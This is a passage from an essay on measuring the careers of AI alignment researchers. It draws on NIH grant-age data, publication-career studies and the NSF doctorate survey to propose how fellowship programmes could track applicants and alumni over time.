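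These annual totals don't show how many rejected applicants succeeded later. The ten-year limit also keeps the ages low, because people who take longer move into another category. In 2025, that category had 7,639 applicants who were new to NIH funding. Ten percent of them succeeded, with a median age of 47. An alignment programme that reported only alumni who became leads within five years would understate its typical time to lead in the same way.

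The age at which people win their first grant also doesn't show how long they took to get there. Two people who win one at 42 may have finished their doctorates at 28 and 36, which makes the time since the doctorate 14 years for one and six for the other. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues instead measured the time from a PhD to a first R01 from the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, and found that it was longer for people who won their grants between 2010 and 2016 than for those who won them between 1996 and 2002. This is closer to the measure needed for alignment researchers, but it still covers only people who won a grant.

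Even within NIH, the result depends on which grant marks independence. In 2025, the median age was 34 for the 12 people whose first major award was a DP5, 43 for a standard R01 and 46 for a U01. NIH attributes some of these differences to the career stages it designed the grants for. A change in the mix of grants can therefore look like a change in how fast people progress. The R35, whose recipients are younger than R01 recipients, rose from 10 percent of first awards in 2024 to 17 percent in 2025. This may partly explain why the overall median age fell from 43 to 42.

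*Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* cautions that NIH's definition of a first-time investigator has also changed over time, which makes ages at first major award harder to compare across years. The paper gives an average of 42.4 for people with PhDs in 2011, and the average in 2025 was 42.1.

The figure of 42 is a poor forecast for alignment researchers, because medical scientists often need a major grant before they can run a laboratory, while a company can give an alignment researcher a team without one. NIH's figures are more useful as an example of how to publish a definition, the results and the number of unsuccessful applicants.

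### Scientists who never lead a paper

Publication records can include people who never apply for a major grant. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) used such records to study careers in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. It distinguished lead authors from supporting authors, who appear on papers but never lead one. The data covered 71,164 astronomers, 20,704 ecologists and 17,646 roboticists, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams*.

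Milojević and colleagues found that the share of scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors rose from 25 percent in the 1960s to 60 percent. The time it took for half of an entering cohort to leave fell from 35 years for the 1960s to five years for the 2010s.

Leading a paper is easier than leading research in the sense used here, because a doctoral student can lead a paper on a question chosen by a professor. Even so, most recent scientists in these fields never led a paper. Many of them did work that large teams need, such as statistical analysis or operating specialised instruments. As alignment teams grow, many of their researchers may also spend their careers contributing without leading, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a contributor with eight years' experience will eventually lead research.

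Milojević and colleagues found statistically significant links between early productivity and career length, but neither productivity nor citations reliably predicted how long a particular person's career would last. This suggests that programmes should be cautious about forecasting leadership from a fellow's first paper.

According to The Scientist's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*, the study dates entry from a scientist's first paper in the discipline's main journals. This gives every author a clear entry date, but it omits anyone who trained in the field and never published. The researchers also couldn't tell where people went after they stopped publishing, and some may have moved to industrial research or teaching. Their *Reply to Hanlon* (2019) acknowledges concerns about how to treat research and non-research roles in science. Publications would be an even less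 complete record of careers in alignment, where companies keep some research internal and much other work appears only on forums.

Measured retention in science also depends on how broadly researchers define the field. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) followed 137,715 men who began publishing in 2000, and 120,366 of them (87 percent) were still active after five years. The later period probably explains part of the difference between this group and the 2010s researchers, half of whom left within five years. But an ecologist who moves to another discipline may also count as having left ecology while remaining active in science. The same problem arises when someone moves from alignment to another area of machine learning.

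The study calculated the departure rate as the Kaplan–Meier estimator does, dividing the number of people who left by the number still active. For instance, 4.7 percent of the men active after five years ended their publishing careers in the next year. The rate rose sharply at the end of the data for every cohort, probably in part because some people who seemed to have stopped publishing were only between papers. An alignment programme that counted everyone without a current job as having left would probably see a similar rise in its latest figures.

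### Following people after they leave

The best model for following people wherever they go is the *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)*, run by the US National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Every two years since 1973, the survey has collected data on the work of people with American research doctorates in science, engineering or health. The 2023 sample of 125,262 people represented about 1.2 million. Participants stay in the survey if they move to private industry or another country, or stop working.

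It can do this because it starts with a nearly complete list. Another NCSES survey covers everyone who receives a research doctorate in the United States. According to NCSES, its 2023 list contained 57,862 people from 459 institutions and was compiled from sources such as commencement lists and dissertation databases. The list includes people whether or not they later succeed or answer the questionnaire.

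In 2023, 65 percent of the people sampled for the Survey of Doctorate Recipients responded. Without assumptions about the rest, any percentage for the whole sample could lie anywhere in a 35-point range, compared with a 54-point range for MATS's 2024 survey. NCSES narrows this uncertainty by giving more weight to respondents who resemble those who didn't reply in traits such as field, degree year and citizenship.

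Before 2010, the survey left out people living abroad, and it didn't fully include them until 2015. A scientist who moved from Boston to Zurich could therefore disappear from the statistics without leaving science. Alignment programmes that recruit internationally are likely to have many alumni who move abroad.

The survey is useful for timing careers mostly because it asks the same people repeatedly. NCSES has published a file that follows one group from 2015 to 2019, and its *SDR 2023 OMB Supporting Statement Part B* describes a plan to maintain a panel until 2025, which would give ten years of data. But the main variables include things like employment status and occupation, not the date when someone reached research independence. A programme could copy the design but would have to add its own questions about leadership.

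### The records alignment programmes would need

A better dataset would list everyone who accepted a place, including people who quit in the first week. For each person, it would record the first day of the programme, any earlier programmes, and previous research experience. Programmes should also agree on a shared code for each person, so that someone who attends several programmes is counted as a newcomer only once.

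The next step is to compile a dated history of each person's roles. Besides job titles, it should show who chose the research question and how many people the person directed. A hypothetical fellow called Ben might have the following history.

| Start | End | Role | Who chose the question | People directed |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| February 2027 | April 2027 | Fellow | Mentor | 0 |
| June 2027 | August 2028 | Research engineer at an AI company | Manager | 0 |
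| September 2028 | February 2029 | Analyst at a bank | Not alignment research | 0 |
| March 2029 | December 2029 | Researcher at a nonprofit | Ben | 0 |
| January 2030 | Present | Researcher at the same nonprofit | Ben | 2 |

Ben became a lead in January 2030, almost three years after his fellowship began. His LinkedIn page wouldn't show this, because his title didn't change. A survey in December 2028 would have counted him as having left, and a programme that stopped contacting leavers would never have learned that he came back.

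To build such histories, programmes would have to contact the same people repeatedly, and once a year seems reasonable in a field that changes this fast. The questionnaire could be very short if it showed people their previous answers and asked what had changed, as NCSES does with some respondents. Ben would see that he was a researcher with nobody reporting to him, then enter the month when that changed. If he couldn't remember the month, the programme should record that the change happened between the two surveys. Charniga and colleagues advise against substituting the midpoint, because it can bias the result.

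NCSES drops some people from its panel after they fail to respond to two or three consecutive surveys, which is understandable with more than 100,000 people to contact. Programmes should not copy this, because in a fellowship round of 60, the six people who never reply might include most of those who left the field. It would be worth telephoning them or asking former colleagues where they went.

**The record should include when each person left and where they went.** It should distinguish people who left alignment research from people who are looking for work, have refused to take part or can't be found. It should also show whether someone who left now leads research in another field. That person isn't an alignment lead but might have become one had they stayed, and a funder would probably want to know how often experienced people leave the field.

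**Rejected applicants should be in the dataset too**, as they are in NIH's figures. A programme could ask for permission on the application form and record each applicant's score, the stage at which it rejected them and any other programme they later joined. It could then compare people just above and just below the cut-off. Some rejected applicants will get into another fellowship, so the comparison would measure the effect of a place on this programme rather than the effect of having any training.

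Even a large effect would be hard to detect with data from one round. Suppose 30 percent of accepted applicants near the cut-off lead research within five years, compared with 20 percent of those rejected. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for the 10-point difference is about 12 points. With 400 in each group, it falls to about 6. Programmes would therefore have to combine several rounds, and probably share data with one another.

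Sharing such detailed histories creates a privacy problem, even without names. In a small field, colleagues could easily identify the only biologist from a particular fellowship round who founded an organisation and then left to work at a bank. The National Science Foundation faces the same risk with a far larger population, so it allows longitudinal analysis of its doctorate survey only within a restricted environment.

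Alignment programmes could give the data to an independent organisation that keeps names and contact details separate from career histories. Approved researchers could run their analyses on its computers without taking a copy. Alumni might also answer an independent organisation more honestly, because they may not want to tell a programme that they regret attending it, particularly if its staff recommend people for jobs. Participants should be able to withdraw their history, but the programme should still count them among those who started and record their outcomes as unknown.

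The organisation could still publish the most important results for each intake at one-year intervals: how many people had started, how many had become leads, how many had left before doing so, how many were still contributors and how many it couldn't trace. It could combine small intakes so that nobody was identifiable. Anyone could then calculate the share who had become leads after three or five years, and how much the untraced people might change it.
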